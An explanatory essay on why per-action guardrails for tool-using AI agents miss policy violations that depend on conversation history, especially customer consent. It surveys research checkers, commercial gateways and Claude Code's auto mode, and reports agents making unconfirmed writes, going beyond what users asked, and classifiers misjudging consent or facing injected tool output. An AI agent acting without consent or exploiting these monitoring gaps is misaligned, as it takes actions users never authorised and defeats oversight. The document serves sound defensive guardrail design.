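# Why guardrails that check one action at a time miss violations spread across a conversation's history

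## How tool-using agents are guarded

An AI agent is a language model that acts on a user's behalf by calling tools in a loop. A tool is a function that a developer has written and described to the model, such as one that looks up an order, books a flight or sends an email. Companies that use agents for customer service usually also give them a policy, a set of written rules the agents must follow. Because a wrong call can move money or delete records, developers add automatic checks called guardrails.

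Many guardrails are per-action guardrails, which evaluate each proposed tool call on its own. Such a guardrail can block every refund above $500, but it cannot check whether the customer agreed to a $40 refund, because any agreement would be in an earlier message.

### The agent loop

A session starts when the user sends a message, which the application passes to the model with the policy and a description of each available tool. *Running agents*, part of OpenAI's documentation for its agent-building software, describes the steps that follow. The software calls the model and inspects the output. If the output contains tool calls, the software executes them and calls the model again with the results. If the model has handed the task to a more specialised agent, the software switches to that agent and continues. The run ends when the model produces a final answer and no tool work remains.

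OpenAI's *Function calling* describes a tool call as a model response that names a function and supplies its arguments. The developer's application, not the model, runs the matching code and sends the output back with an identifier that ties it to the call. A check placed between the request and the execution can therefore prevent the action.

One user message may lead to several passes through this loop, and one model response may contain several tool calls. The model works only from the text it receives on each pass, so the conversation history has to be saved and supplied again when the user sends a new message. OpenAI lets developers keep that history in their own application, in a session store or on OpenAI's servers. The history is therefore normally available somewhere, but whether a particular guardrail receives it is a separate design decision.

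A read-only tool call fetches information, such as the delivery status of an order, while a mutating call changes something outside the conversation, for example by issuing a refund or deleting a record. *POLICYGUARD* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) describes a checking system for customer-service agents and lists six mutating tools for an airline's agent: booking a reservation, cancelling one, changing its flights, its passengers or its baggage, and sending a compensation certificate. The system inspects only mutating calls, which avoids the overhead of checking every lookup. This is reasonable, but a lookup can still cause harm, because it puts data into the conversation that the agent may later repeat to someone who should not have it.

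### A refund, step by step

Suppose a shop's agent has two tools, `look_up_order`, which is read-only, and `issue_refund`, which is mutating. The shop's policy requires the agent to identify the customer, state the refund and get a yes before issuing it. These rules condense the retail policy in *τ-bench* (2024), by Yao, Shinn and colleagues, which requires the agent to authenticate the customer by email address, or by name and zip code, then list the details of any consequential change and obtain explicit confirmation.

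A session that complies with the shop's policy could run like this:

1. The customer reports that the kettle in order 1182 arrived broken, gives the email address dana@example.com and asks for the money back.
2. The agent calls `look_up_order(order_id="1182")`.
3. The tool returns the order: one kettle, delivered, $40 paid by card, account address dana@example.com.
4. The agent offers to refund $40 to the card and asks whether to go ahead.
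5. The customer answers yes.
6. The agent calls `issue_refund(order_id="1182", amount=40)`.

This ordered record of messages, tool calls and tool results is the session's trace. Lines 1 and 3 are enough to identify the customer under this policy's modest standard, because the address in the message matches the one on the account. In line 4 the agent states the refund, and in line 5 the customer consents to it. The agent could have produced an identical line 6 even if the customer had never answered.

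The trace does not include the model's private reasoning. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) also exclude it in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*. They replay recorded agent sessions through a rule checker, and their monitors have access only to the messages, tool calls and results.

In OpenAI's scheme, the six lines span two runs. The first ends with the agent's question in line 4, because the loop treats a question to the customer as a final answer. The customer's yes starts the second run, which includes the refund call. A check that keeps no record between runs would therefore miss the lookup and the offer.

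### Where a check can sit

OpenAI's agent software lets a developer attach checks to the user's input, to a proposed tool call, to the tool's result and to the agent's reply. OpenAI's *Guardrails* gives a worked example of each.

An input guardrail receives the same input as the agent. In OpenAI's example, a second model checks whether a message to a customer-support agent is a request for help with mathematics homework, and the software stops the run if it is. By default the check runs alongside the agent to save time, so the agent may already have executed a tool before the check finishes. Developers can instead make the agent wait for the result. In the refund case, an input guardrail could screen the complaint in line 1 for abuse or for requests outside the shop's business, but no refund has been proposed yet.

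A tool input guardrail runs after the model requests a call and before the application executes it. It can allow the call, skip it and return a message to the model, or halt the whole run with an error. OpenAI's sample check parses the call's arguments and rejects any text containing the opening characters of a secret key. Other typical rules for this position, given by Kekatos and colleagues, refuse transfers above a set amount or restrict the agent to tools approved for the task. For the shop, this is the last automatic check before line 6 takes effect.

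According to OpenAI's documentation, a tool input guardrail receives a *ToolInputGuardrailData* object with three parts: the agent, a context object for the run, and the call with its name, arguments and identifier. The object has no separate field for the conversation. A developer could record earlier events in the context object and have the guardrail consult them, so rules about history are possible. But the developer has to decide which events to record and write the code to record them.

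A tool output guardrail runs after a tool executes and can replace the result with a rejection message before the model receives it. It is well suited to stripping a card number from the order record in line 3 or checking a fetched web page for suspicious instructions. It can't prevent a refund, because the money has already been sent when it runs. An output guardrail inspects the final reply and could catch a wrong amount in the offer in line 4.

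Coverage has gaps even when every check works as designed. Input guardrails run only for the first agent in a chain and output guardrails only for the last, so an agent in the middle gets neither. Tool guardrails cover functions the developer defines, but not OpenAI's hosted tools or the built-in tools for operating a computer, running shell commands and applying patches. When a manager agent directs others, OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* recommends putting validation next to the tool that creates the side effect.

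The same guide describes human approval. A developer marks a tool as needing approval, such as the order-cancelling tool in OpenAI's example. When the model requests that tool, the software pauses the run and returns the pending call to the application. A person or an automated policy then approves or rejects the call, and the run resumes. The approval is recorded as a decision about that specific call. The customer's yes in line 5 is similar, but it is an ordinary chat message sent before the call exists, so a monitor has to work out from the wording what the customer agreed to.

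Some rules need no guardrail because the tool enforces them. Yao and colleagues wrote their retail tools so that a payment method missing from the customer's profile produces an error. They left other rules to the agent. For example, the airline tool accepts any number of paid bags the agent enters, although the policy sets a free allowance by membership tier and cabin class. A tool can readily check facts in its own database, but it would need more than that to check what the customer was told.

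Checks that run at the same point can have different amounts of information. Kang and colleagues' system sits between the agent and its tools, as a tool input guardrail does, but it receives the whole conversation along with the proposed call. A trajectory-level monitor is a check that bases its decision on the trace so far, or on a summary it keeps of that trace.

### The benchmarks

Researchers test agents and their guardrails on shared sets of tasks or recordings. Some sets involve ordinary customers and others involve attacks, and a monitor that does well on one kind may do badly on the other.

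τ-bench puts an agent in customer service under a written policy, with 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks, while a language model plays the customer. Yao and colleagues score a session by comparing the final database with the single outcome that the policy and the customer's wishes allow, and by checking that the agent's replies contain any required information.

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added a telecom domain of 114 tasks in which the simulated customer also has tools, such as a switch for a phone's airplane mode. The agent has to talk the customer through part of the repair because it can't change some of the settings itself.

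*SOPBench* (Li, 2025) tests agents on standard operating procedures, the prescribed steps for a piece of work, using 167 tools and more than 900 test cases across seven customer-service domains. The design is clearest in an earlier version, *AgentOrca* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which ties each service to the checks that must precede it. Before a driving test, for example, the agent must check the applicant's age and that they have passed a knowledge test. *AgentOrca* uses a program to verify that the agent made those checks rather than guessing the right answer.

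*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a security benchmark with four simulated environments (office work, Slack messaging, travel booking and banking). It combines 97 user tasks with attackers' goals to make 629 security cases. Each case uses prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in data that a tool returns, such as an email in the user's inbox.

STAC consists of 483 recorded attack chains, each spread over several conversational turns. Kekatos and colleagues describe each chain as a series of tool calls that look ordinary individually, followed by a harmful final step that is recorded separately.

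*R-Judge* (Yuan, He and colleagues, 2024) contains 569 records of agents at work in programming, smart homes, software, the web and finance. It has no live tasks either. Human annotators labelled each record safe or unsafe. Kekatos and colleagues count 571 records in the set they replayed.

These collections were mostly built to score agents or attacks, and they leave out some of what a history-reading monitor would need.

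### Two measures

Kang and colleagues report their main results as pass^4, the share of tasks an agent completes correctly in all four attempts. The measure comes from τ-bench, where Yao and colleagues define pass^k as the chance that k independent attempts at the same task all succeed, averaged over tasks. If an agent makes n attempts at a task and c succeed, the estimate for that task is C(c, k) / C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For pass^4, six successes in eight attempts give C(6, 4) / C(8, 4) = 15/70, or about 0.21. With exactly four attempts, the estimate is 1 if all succeed and 0 otherwise.

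The measure is meant to capture reliability. An agent with an independent 90% chance of success on every attempt at every task has an expected pass^4 of about 66%, since 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66. An agent that always succeeds on 90% of the tasks and always fails on the rest has the same average success rate, but its pass^4 is 90%. The better-known pass@k favors the first agent instead, because it counts a task as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds. That suits a programmer who can test several candidate solutions and keep one, but not a customer, who gets only one attempt.

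For a guarded agent, pass^4 also reflects some of the effect of over-blocking, which is when the guardrail stops calls that the policy allows. If the guardrail refuses a legitimate refund and the agent does not recover, the task fails. Pass^4 detects procedural violations less reliably. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can issue a return without asking the customer and still receive full marks, because the final database is correct.

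Kekatos and colleagues define a monitor's benign firing rate as the share of legitimate runs on which at least one rule fires. If a monitor raises an alarm in 30 of 200 legitimate sessions, the rate is 15%, whether each of those sessions had one alarm or five. Longer sessions are more likely to trigger a false alarm. A monitor that wrongly flags 1% of calls, independently of one another, will fire at least once in about 18% of sessions with 20 calls. The rate means little without the monitor's detection rate, since a monitor that never fires has a perfect benign firing rate. It also doesn't directly measure failed tasks, because Kekatos and colleagues work from recordings, in which the agent can't respond to a block by asking the customer for the missing confirmation and trying again.

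## Why one call can be allowed after one history and forbidden after another

In the refund session above, the agent could have issued an identical $40 refund without the customer's approval. A per-action guardrail would return the same decision in both cases, so it would be wrong in one of them.

The rule that requires the customer's agreement is history-dependent, meaning the same call can comply with it after one trace and violate it after another. A guard that receives only the call makes errors on such rules, and no improvement to its code or model can remove them. Kang and colleagues prove this in an appendix to *POLICYGUARD* and calculate the size of the error.

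### The error from leaving out the history

The proof treats a guard as a forecaster that estimates how likely a call is to comply with the policy. Let A be the proposed call and H the conversation and tool use that came before it. Let Y be 1 if the call complies and 0 otherwise. The compliance probability, p(H, A), is the probability that Y = 1 given H and A. It can be strictly between 0 and 1, for example when the customer's answer was ambiguous.

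A per-action guard does not receive H, so its forecast g(A) depends only on the call. Kang and colleagues score the forecast by its squared error, (Y − g(A))². A forecast of 0.9 has an error of 0.01 if the call complies and 0.81 if it does not.

The lowest average error that any such guard can reach is

E[p(1 − p)] + E[Var(p | A)]

where E is the average over all sessions and Var(p | A) is the variance of the compliance probability across the histories that end in the same call. A guard that receives the history and forecasts p exactly has an average error of only E[p(1 − p)]. Leaving out the history therefore adds exactly E[Var(p | A)].

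The proof has three steps:

1. Fix one history and one call, and let the guard forecast g. The call complies with probability p, at a cost of (1 − g)², and violates the policy with probability 1 − p, at a cost of g². The expected error is p(1 − g)² + (1 − p)g², which simplifies to p(1 − p) + (p − g)².
2. The forecast has no effect on p(1 − p). A guard that receives the history can choose g = p, which makes (p − g)² zero.
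3. A per-action guard has to use the same g for every history that ends in the same call. The number with the smallest average squared distance from a set of values is their mean, and that smallest distance is the variance. Averaging over all calls gives E[Var(p | A)].

Suppose an airline's agent makes many identical booking calls. In 90% of cases the customer has confirmed the booking, so p = 1, and in the other 10% the customer has not, so p = 0. The best forecast from the call alone is 0.9, and its average squared error is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09. A guard with the full history would make no error here, so all of the 0.09 comes from leaving out the history.

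The history may also leave some doubt about whether a call is allowed. If p is 0.95 after an apparent confirmation and 0.05 otherwise, even a guard that reads everything has an average error of 0.0475. Leaving out the history then adds 0.0729 to that error.

The added error depends on how often the agent breaks the rule. If a share q of identical calls certainly comply and the rest certainly do not, the added error is q(1 − q). It peaks at 0.25, when half of the calls comply, and is only 0.0099 for an agent that skips the confirmation once in a hundred bookings. A per-action guard looks accurate on that agent, but it cannot identify the one bad booking.

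A guard that always treats identical calls alike must either pass every booking, including the unconfirmed ones, or block every booking, including the confirmed ones. In the example, passing everything is wrong for 10% of calls and blocking everything is wrong for 90%. Blocking at random doesn't help, because a guard that randomly stops 30% of the unconfirmed bookings also stops 30% of the confirmed ones.

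Kang and colleagues saw extreme over-blocking when they removed the dialogue from the input of their own checker, a language model. The checker still had the policy and the earlier tool calls and results, but it allowed no changes in 104 simulated sessions where the task required a change.

The theorem is a standard decomposition of prediction error, as its authors acknowledge. In practice, it means that a larger model or more computation cannot make up for the missing input. It does not guarantee that a guard with the full history will interpret that history correctly.

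### Four traces made of permitted calls

Consent is only one way in which history can matter. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, describe ContrAgent, a rule checker that follows an agent's tool calls through a session. They illustrate its purpose with four rules. For each rule they built a minimal violating trace in which every call is legitimate individually, because the same calls also occur in a compliant trace. Short traces that fit the four rules look like this:

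| Rule | Compliant trace | Violating trace |
|---|---|---|
| A refund requires an earlier policy check | check policy, refund | refund, check policy |
| A client's file must not change after the money-laundering check | change file, run check | run check, change file |
| A session may contain at most two transfers | transfer, transfer | transfer, transfer, transfer |
| After reading untrusted content, the agent must get a new confirmation before sending anything | read web page, reconfirm, send | read web page, send |

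In the refund and client-file examples, the two traces contain the same calls in opposite orders, so a list of permitted calls cannot distinguish them. The third transfer may be identical to the first two and is a violation only because of the count. In the last example, the agent has skipped a step, and the send call contains no sign of the omission.

ContrAgent caught all four violations and raised no alarm on the compliant control, while a guard without memory caught none. Xiao and colleagues chose the traces so that a guard without memory had to fail. The result therefore illustrates the problem but doesn't measure how often it occurs. Their printed formula for the untrusted-content rule is also looser than the rule's wording. It requires a reconfirmation before the first send but has no term for reading untrusted content, so it would accept a confirmation the user gave before the agent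 opened the web page.

### How common these rules are

Kang and colleagues split the τ²-bench airline policy by hand into 43 requirements to see how much of a real policy depends on the conversation's history. They classed 14 as argument-level, meaning a program can check them from the call's arguments and some fixed arithmetic, as with the limit of five passengers per booking. Checking the other 29 (67%) requires the dialogue, the result of an earlier read-only call, or both.

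All five cancellation rules need more information than the call's arguments contain, as do six of the seven rules on refunds and compensation. Only six of the 13 booking rules do, because a booking call's arguments list the passengers, cabin and payment methods.

Only some of the 29 requirements strictly depend on the history. The catalogue labels 15 as needing only the dialogue, ten as needing only a tool result and four as needing both. One of the ten forbids changes to the flights in a basic-economy reservation, which a guard can enforce without any earlier message if it can look up the reservation. A guard therefore needs information from the conversation for 19 of the 43 requirements, or 44%.

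The count of 29 also depends on judgement calls. Kang and colleagues identify three requirements as borderline, and moving them to the argument-level class would reduce the count to 26. Several requirements, such as the ban on subjective recommendations, govern what the agent tells the customer rather than its tool calls.

Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *POLICYGUIDE*, applied the same classification to the other two τ²-bench domains. None of the 28 retail requirements can be checked from the arguments alone, and of the 50 telecom requirements, only the two-gigabyte cap on a data top-up can. Retail calls refer to orders and items by number, while the order status, available products and gift-card balances are in the database. Half of the retail requirements need only a tool result, so a guard with database access could check them.

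Telecom also differs in that 27 of its 50 requirements require the agent to wait for the outcome of one step before taking another. To settle an overdue bill, for instance, the agent must send a payment request, wait for the customer to accept it, make the payment and then verify that the bill's status is "paid". A guard that runs before the payment call cannot check whether the agent later verifies the status, even if it receives the whole history.

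The researchers who made these counts were developing systems that read the history and had an interest in finding many such rules. But they give the policy line behind each label, so others can check the classification.

### How ToolGuard turns a policy into code

A guard can go beyond the arguments without reading the conversation, by querying the company's data. ToolGuard, a system from IBM Research, does this with code that it generates from the written policy. Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows*, describe the steps that take place before the agent goes into service:

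1. A language model reads the policy and the tool descriptions. For each tool it lists the rules that apply, with the passages of the policy that support them.
2. Further passes look for missed rules, split compound rules into separate ones and merge duplicates. They set aside any rule that a guard could not check before the call with the information available.
3. The model writes examples of compliant and violating requests for each rule. An expert can correct the rules and examples at this point.
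4. A conventional program generates a code skeleton with the data types, the tools' signatures and an empty guard function for each tool. For the τ-bench airline, the skeleton had more than 800 lines.
5. A language model turns the examples into tests, writes a separate function for each rule and revises the code until it passes the tests or reaches a limit on attempts.

Once the agent is deployed, each tool's guard runs just before the tool does. If every rule's function succeeds, the call goes ahead. Otherwise the agent receives an explanation of the violated rule and has to revise its plan.

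Under the airline's policy, the same cancellation call can be allowed or forbidden depending on several conditions. A customer may cancel within 24 hours of booking, or if the airline has cancelled the flight. Otherwise, an economy passenger needs travel insurance that covers the reason for cancelling. In every case, the agent must first get explicit confirmation.

The `cancel_reservation` call contains only a reservation number, but the guard can use a read-only tool to fetch the reservation. It can then compare the booking time with the current time and check whether the customer bought insurance. The lookup does not return the customer's reason for cancelling or their confirmation, which are in the conversation.

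Accounts differ on whether ToolGuard can read that conversation. Zwerdling and colleagues list the chat history among a guard's inputs and mention consent to a cancellation as something it can validate. Kang and colleagues, who tested ToolGuard for *POLICYGUARD*, report there that its generated guards receive no chat history, but in *POLICYGUIDE* they write that ToolGuard can use it. The likely explanation is that ToolGuard's design includes the chat history but the guards in their tests did not receive it. Even with the chat history as input, ordinary Python code would have to match words to recognise a confirmation, or call a language model to interpret it.

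With guards generated by the older models GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, this approach raised an agent's average success rate from 45% to 68.5% on 22 airline tasks with forbidden requests. *Policies (Beta)* describes a ToolGuard component for Langflow, a visual tool for building agents. But Zwerdling and colleagues point out that ToolGuard, like any guard that waits for a tool call, cannot detect when an agent fails to make a call the policy requires.

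### A commercial gateway

Some companies check agents' tool calls in a gateway, a service that carries traffic between agents and tools. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells one as part of Amazon Bedrock AgentCore. Its policy feature became generally available on 3 March 2026 (AWS, *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). The policy check runs outside the agent's code, so a faulty agent cannot skip it on calls that go through the gateway. Customers write their rules in Cedar, an open-source policy language from AWS, or describe them in English for automatic conversion.

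In an example from AWS, an agent requests a refund of 450 for order 12345. The gateway builds an authorization request from the caller's user ID, the name of the refund tool, its own identifier, the order number and the amount. It also attaches details from the caller's login token, such as a role.

According to AWS's *Schema constraints*, a rule's only context is the tool's input parameters, although AWS's *Temporal policies* also mentions conditions on the current time. A Cedar rule can therefore limit refunds by amount and by the caller's role, but it cannot require the customer's agreement or an earlier policy check.

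InfoQ (2026) points out that Cedar gives the same answer to the same request regardless of what happened before. This makes decisions easier to audit and lets automated tools reason about a policy. It also means Cedar cannot express a rule about a sequence of actions.

By August 2026 AWS had added temporal policies, which can consult a record of the session's earlier events. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026), a copy of an AWS post, gives three failures that a check of single requests would miss:

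- An agent looks up a customer, makes up a different account number and transfers money to the wrong account.
- An agent stuck in a loop executes dozens of trades, and nothing tracks the total.
- An agent both approves and denies the same insurance claim within seconds.

Customers write the new rules in Dogwood, a language that extends Cedar. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, one Dogwood policy can combine conditions on the current call with conditions on the session. AgentCore now evaluates each call in isolation only for customers whose policies are all standard Cedar.

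### What different guards can decide

Grading guards by the information they receive is more informative than grading them by the technique they use. If a formal solver and a language model both receive only the current call's arguments, neither can detect a violation that depends on earlier calls.

| Information the guard receives | A rule it can then check | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The call's arguments | A booking has at most five passengers | Standard Cedar policies in AgentCore |
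| Current database records | Basic-economy flights cannot change | ToolGuard |
| Earlier calls and their results | A refund requires an earlier policy check | ContrAgent; AgentCore's temporal policies |
| The dialogue | The customer confirmed the booking after seeing its details | The *POLICYGUARD* checker |

Kang and colleagues list ToolGuard as receiving only arguments in a similar comparison of nine systems. This understates its access, because in their own tests ToolGuard's guards made seven to ten read-only calls per session on tasks that required a change.

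The levels are not strictly cumulative, since a guard may have the dialogue but no database access. The *POLICYGUARD* checker reads the conversation and the results of the agent's lookups but makes none itself. If the agent never fetched the reservation, the checker can only block the call and tell the agent to fetch it.

Having access to a message also doesn't ensure that a guardrail will interpret it correctly. ContrAgent can search messages for text patterns, which would find an exact phrase but could miss a customer who agrees in other words. Kang and colleagues criticize PCAS, a rule engine that receives message text, for the same limitation, because its published airline policy looks for keywords from hand-picked lists.

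### Whether a stored flag is enough

Instead of reading the history, a guard can check a stored flag such as `refund_confirmed = true`, for instance in the context object of OpenAI's software. This works if something has recorded the relevant event there. The stored state then serves as the guard's memory, and its decision depends on both the call and that memory.

The same proof applies when the guard also checks a stored state S. The added error becomes E[Var(p | A, S)], the variance that remains among histories with the same call and the same stored state. An accurate confirmation flag reduces the added error in the booking example from 0.09 to zero. If the software fails to record one confirmation in ten, the added error is about 0.047. A guard that requires the flag would then block every unconfirmed booking but also a tenth of the confirmed ones.

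Sometimes the database already contains the information a guard needs. In the τ²-bench retail domain, an order can't be modified again once the agent has changed its items. A guard can therefore block a second change by looking up the order's status, without keeping its own record of earlier calls. The database stores that status because the shop's own systems use it, but those systems have no similar reason to record that a customer typed "yes, go ahead" in a chat.

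The flag is also only as reliable as whatever sets it. If the agent sets it and misreads the customer, it will record a confirmation that never happened, and the guard will allow the call. A confirmation button that writes the customer's choice straight to the database avoids this problem.

The stored record needs enough detail to check the rule. A bare `approved = true` could authorise any number of later actions. An AWS example permits a share sale only if an approval for the same stock and number of shares occurred within the previous hour.

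An example rule in the copied AWS post is less precise. It requires approval for trades of $25,000 or more and accepts an approval only if no trade has gone through since, so each approval covers one trade. But the rule does not compare the stock or the amount with what the adviser approved. An approval for a $30,000 purchase would also allow a $50,000 purchase of another stock, and a small trade made before the approved purchase would use up the approval.

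ContrAgent stores counters and named facts, such as the number of transfers so far or the caller's identity, and updates them at each event. It does not need to reread the trace, so the computation per check does not grow with the length of the session. Xiao and colleagues note that the counters depend on the surrounding software to report events faithfully.

AgentCore's temporal policies consider only events from the last 24 hours of the current session. The caller supplies the session's identifier, and AWS warns that a new session restarts the count. A limit of two transfers per session therefore does not stop a caller from making a third transfer in another session.

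## Whether the user consented

In the refund session, the customer's consent consists of two messages, the agent's offer to refund $40 to the card and the customer's yes. A guard that only looks for a yes somewhere in the conversation would accept refunds the customer never agreed to, because it doesn't check which offer the yes answered. A customer's agreement may also no longer be valid by the time the agent acts.

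### The parts of consent

Consent is valid only if someone proposed an action and a person entitled to agree then accepted it. It covers only the action and amount proposed. When the agent makes the call, the consent must not have expired, the customer must not have withdrawn it, and the agent must not have already used it.

Each part can fail while the agent's call remains `issue_refund(order_id="1182", amount=40)`:

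| Part that fails | What happened before the call |
|---|---|
| Proposal | The agent asked only whether 1182 was the right order, and the customer answered yes |
| Reply | The agent offered $40, and the customer asked how long refunds take |
| Amount | The agent offered $25 for the damage, and the customer accepted |
| Authority | A person with no rights over the account accepted the offer |
| Expiry | The customer accepted a month ago, and the shop's offers lapse after a week |
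| Withdrawal | The customer accepted, then asked for a new kettle instead |
| Single use | The customer accepted once, and the agent has already refunded the $40 |

A guard can detect only the repeated refund from the tool calls alone. To detect the other failures, it needs the dialogue or a record based on it, and for expired consent it also needs the time of each message. Withdrawal is easy to miss because a guard that stops searching once it finds a suitable approval will not reach the later message that cancels it.

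*Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark built around such contrasts. Each of its 50 scenarios places one operation, with the same arguments, in four contexts. The policy permits the operation in two contexts and forbids it in the other two, so a guardrail that always gives the same answer is wrong half the time. The contexts differ in the evidence of permission, such as its scope, its status or who issued it. Three annotators with security experience labelled all 200 contexts and agreed unanimously on 186.

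Jing and colleagues ran eight guardrail configurations on 160 of these contexts. Two, based on the models Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS Safeguard, made no errors. Another, based on Nemotron, let through 58 of the 80 forbidden operations, and a content-safety filter that served as a control let through 72. Some models can therefore apply a permission rule reliably when given the policy, request and evidence together. A live session is probably harder, because the guard first has to find the evidence among many other messages.

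The same experiments show why a count of blocked calls is a poor measure of a consent check. When asked for a structured review, the smaller Qwen3.5-9B returned no usable decision for 117 to 124 of the 160 contexts, depending on the run. Each failure blocked the operation, so it looked like a correct refusal whenever the operation was forbidden. Adding a second reviewer can also introduce many more errors than it prevents. On 1,215 requests taken from access-control software, adding Safeguard after Qwen3.5-27B prevented one wrong approval but rejected 171 requests that the policy allowed.

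### LeanGuard's confirmation record

A guard doesn't have to search the conversation for consent if other software keeps a record of it. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the software that runs the agent creates the confirmation record, and the agent cannot write to it. The system checks each proposed tool call against rules written in Lean 4, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs.

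For the $40 refund, the procedure would work like this:

1. The agent requests the refund. No confirmation exists, so LeanGuard denies the call and can return a hint to ask the customer.
2. The host builds a proposal from the tool, its arguments, the order, the details shown to the customer and the current revision of the database. The revision is a digest, a short code computed from the data on which permission depends, so it changes when that data changes.
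3. The customer confirms the proposal on a screen that the host controls.
4. The agent requests the refund again. LeanGuard checks that the confirmation matches this exact call and database revision, that the customer has not revoked it and that no earlier call has used it.
5. LeanGuard records the call as dispatched, and only then does the refund tool run.

Under this scheme, a customer's agreement to a $25 refund cannot authorise a $40 one, because the arguments do not match. If the shop sends a replacement kettle after the customer confirms, and the digest includes the order's status, the customer has to confirm again. A second refund fails because the first one used up the confirmation.

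If a connection drops, it may be unclear whether a refund went through, and a simple retry could pay the customer twice. To prevent this, LeanGuard records the dispatch before the tool runs and keeps the confirmation marked as used until the outcome is known. However, a customer may then have to wait for someone to investigate a refund that never went out.

The agent also cannot create a confirmation by writing that the customer has agreed. LeanGuard does not count such a statement as evidence, whether it comes from the agent, a web page or an order note.

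On τ²-bench, LeanGuard stopped 1,702 calls, and 338 of them (about a fifth) were writes the customer hadn't confirmed. The airline domain accounted for 180, retail for 143 and telecom for 15. The agents ran on five Qwen models with 0.8 billion to 27 billion parameters, so the count may not carry over to the strongest current models.

The 338 calls include fewer than 338 separate lapses, because agents often repeated a call after a denial. A call could also break several rules at once. When Sankar and colleagues sorted the denials by what it would take to fix them, they classed only 185 as fixable by the customer's approval, so many of the unconfirmed writes presumably had another problem that approval would not have solved. The count doesn't show how often agents act without consent when nothing stops them, because the unguarded sessions contained no confirmation records to check.

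The least reliable step is turning the conversation into a record of consent. Sankar and colleagues had no real confirmation screen in their τ²-bench experiments, so a separate model call generated confirmations from the proposal, the visible dialogue and the results of completed tool calls. Some were wrong. One approval, for example, left out a payment limit that the customer had set. A language model used to judge the sessions from the dialogue flagged problems with the consent behind 71 calls for which LeanGuard had a matching confirmation. That model also makes mistakes, so 71 is not a count of false confirmations.

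LeanGuard's proof covers whether an unused confirmation exists, not whether the customer meant to give it. The confirmation button described earlier would avoid most of this problem, but a service that works entirely by chat or telephone cannot use one. The expiry of confirmations is also largely untested. LeanGuard's rules for DTap, a security benchmark, require a confirmation within the ten minutes before a sensitive write, but the DTap experiments supplied no confirmations.

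### Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has an auto mode that infers consent from what the user has written. Anthropic introduced it on 24 March 2026, according to Willison's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). Since version 2.1.283, it has been the default for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

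Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system that runs read-only tools and edits to files inside the project directory without a check. It sends most other calls, including shell commands, to a classifier, a separate language model that allows or blocks each one. At launch the classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. A fast first stage errs towards blocking, and a second stage reasons more carefully about the calls the first stage flagged.

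The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's messages or the tool output. Anthropic removes the agent's messages because they could lead the classifier to a bad decision, for instance if the agent claimed that the user had implicitly approved an action earlier. It removes tool output because attackers can plant instructions there.

Anthropic tested the classifier with other inputs on a set of dangerous actions from real sessions. Adding the agent's messages and the tool output made it less accurate. When given only the tool calls, without the user's messages, it let the fewest dangerous actions through but blocked actions that users had plainly requested. Kang and colleagues' checker over-blocked even more severely without the dialogue.

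Leaving out the agent's messages is a problem when the user consents by replying to one of them. In the refund session, a classifier with auto mode's inputs would receive the customer's complaint, the yes and the refund call, but not the agent's offer of $40, so it could not distinguish a yes to $40 from a yes to $25. The design suits programming better, since developers often name the action they want in their own words.

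Auto mode treats what the user asked for as authorised and anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorised until the user approves it. A request to clean up some branches, which are parallel versions of the code, does not permit the agent to delete a whole batch of them. "Can we fix this?" counts as a question rather than an instruction.

Anthropic's current documentation divides the classifier's blocking rules into hard denials and soft denials. Hard denials apply whatever the user wants. Soft denials don't apply if the action falls under a listed exception or the user has directly described that exact action in a message. For example, "force-push this branch" authorises a force push, which overwrites the branch's shared history, but "clean up the repo" does not.

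According to Anthropic's figures from March 2026, the classifier blocked 0.4% of benign actions in a sample of 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees. It allowed about nine (17%) of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone dangerously beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for that rate is roughly 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. In one case, a user had said "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the classifier treated this as permission for a force push. In others, it treated the user's earlier approval of a similar action as permission for the new one. Anthropic says the classifier found "approval-shaped evidence" without checking how much the approval covered. Its engineers tried rewording the classifier's instructions,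 but found no change that did more good than harm.

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) independently tested auto mode with 128 requests in which the user's aim was clear but the exact target, extent or risk was not. The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which newer models have since replaced, and attempted 253 actions that would change something. Auto mode allowed 81.0% of the unauthorized actions and blocked 19.8% of the authorized ones. Only 160 of the actions reached the classifier, because the rest were file edits that auto mode exempts. Among those 160, it allowed 70.3% of the unauthorized actions and blocked 31.9% of the authorized ones.

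Ji and colleagues stress that these rates are not comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately put authorised and unauthorised targets close together, while Anthropic collected its cases from ordinary work. A Claude Opus model labelled the actions, and a human who checked 50 of the labels agreed with 44. Both evaluations suggest that deciding how far a request extends is the hard part, but neither gives the error rate that a typical user should expect. Anthropic has since given the classifier more information, such as whether a repository is public and whether a destructive command would discard unsaved work.

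### Asking again at every action

A system can ask a person to approve each sensitive call just before it runs, so that it doesn't have to interpret the conversation. OpenAI's agent software supports this, as described earlier. *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (Shlomov, Shoham and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar feature in IBM's CUGA agent. CUGA writes code that calls tools, so the feature scans the code for tools on a list, such as those that change a database. If it finds one, it pauses the agent until a person approves. Claude Code also lets users write rules that make it ask for approval before running chosen commands, even in auto mode.

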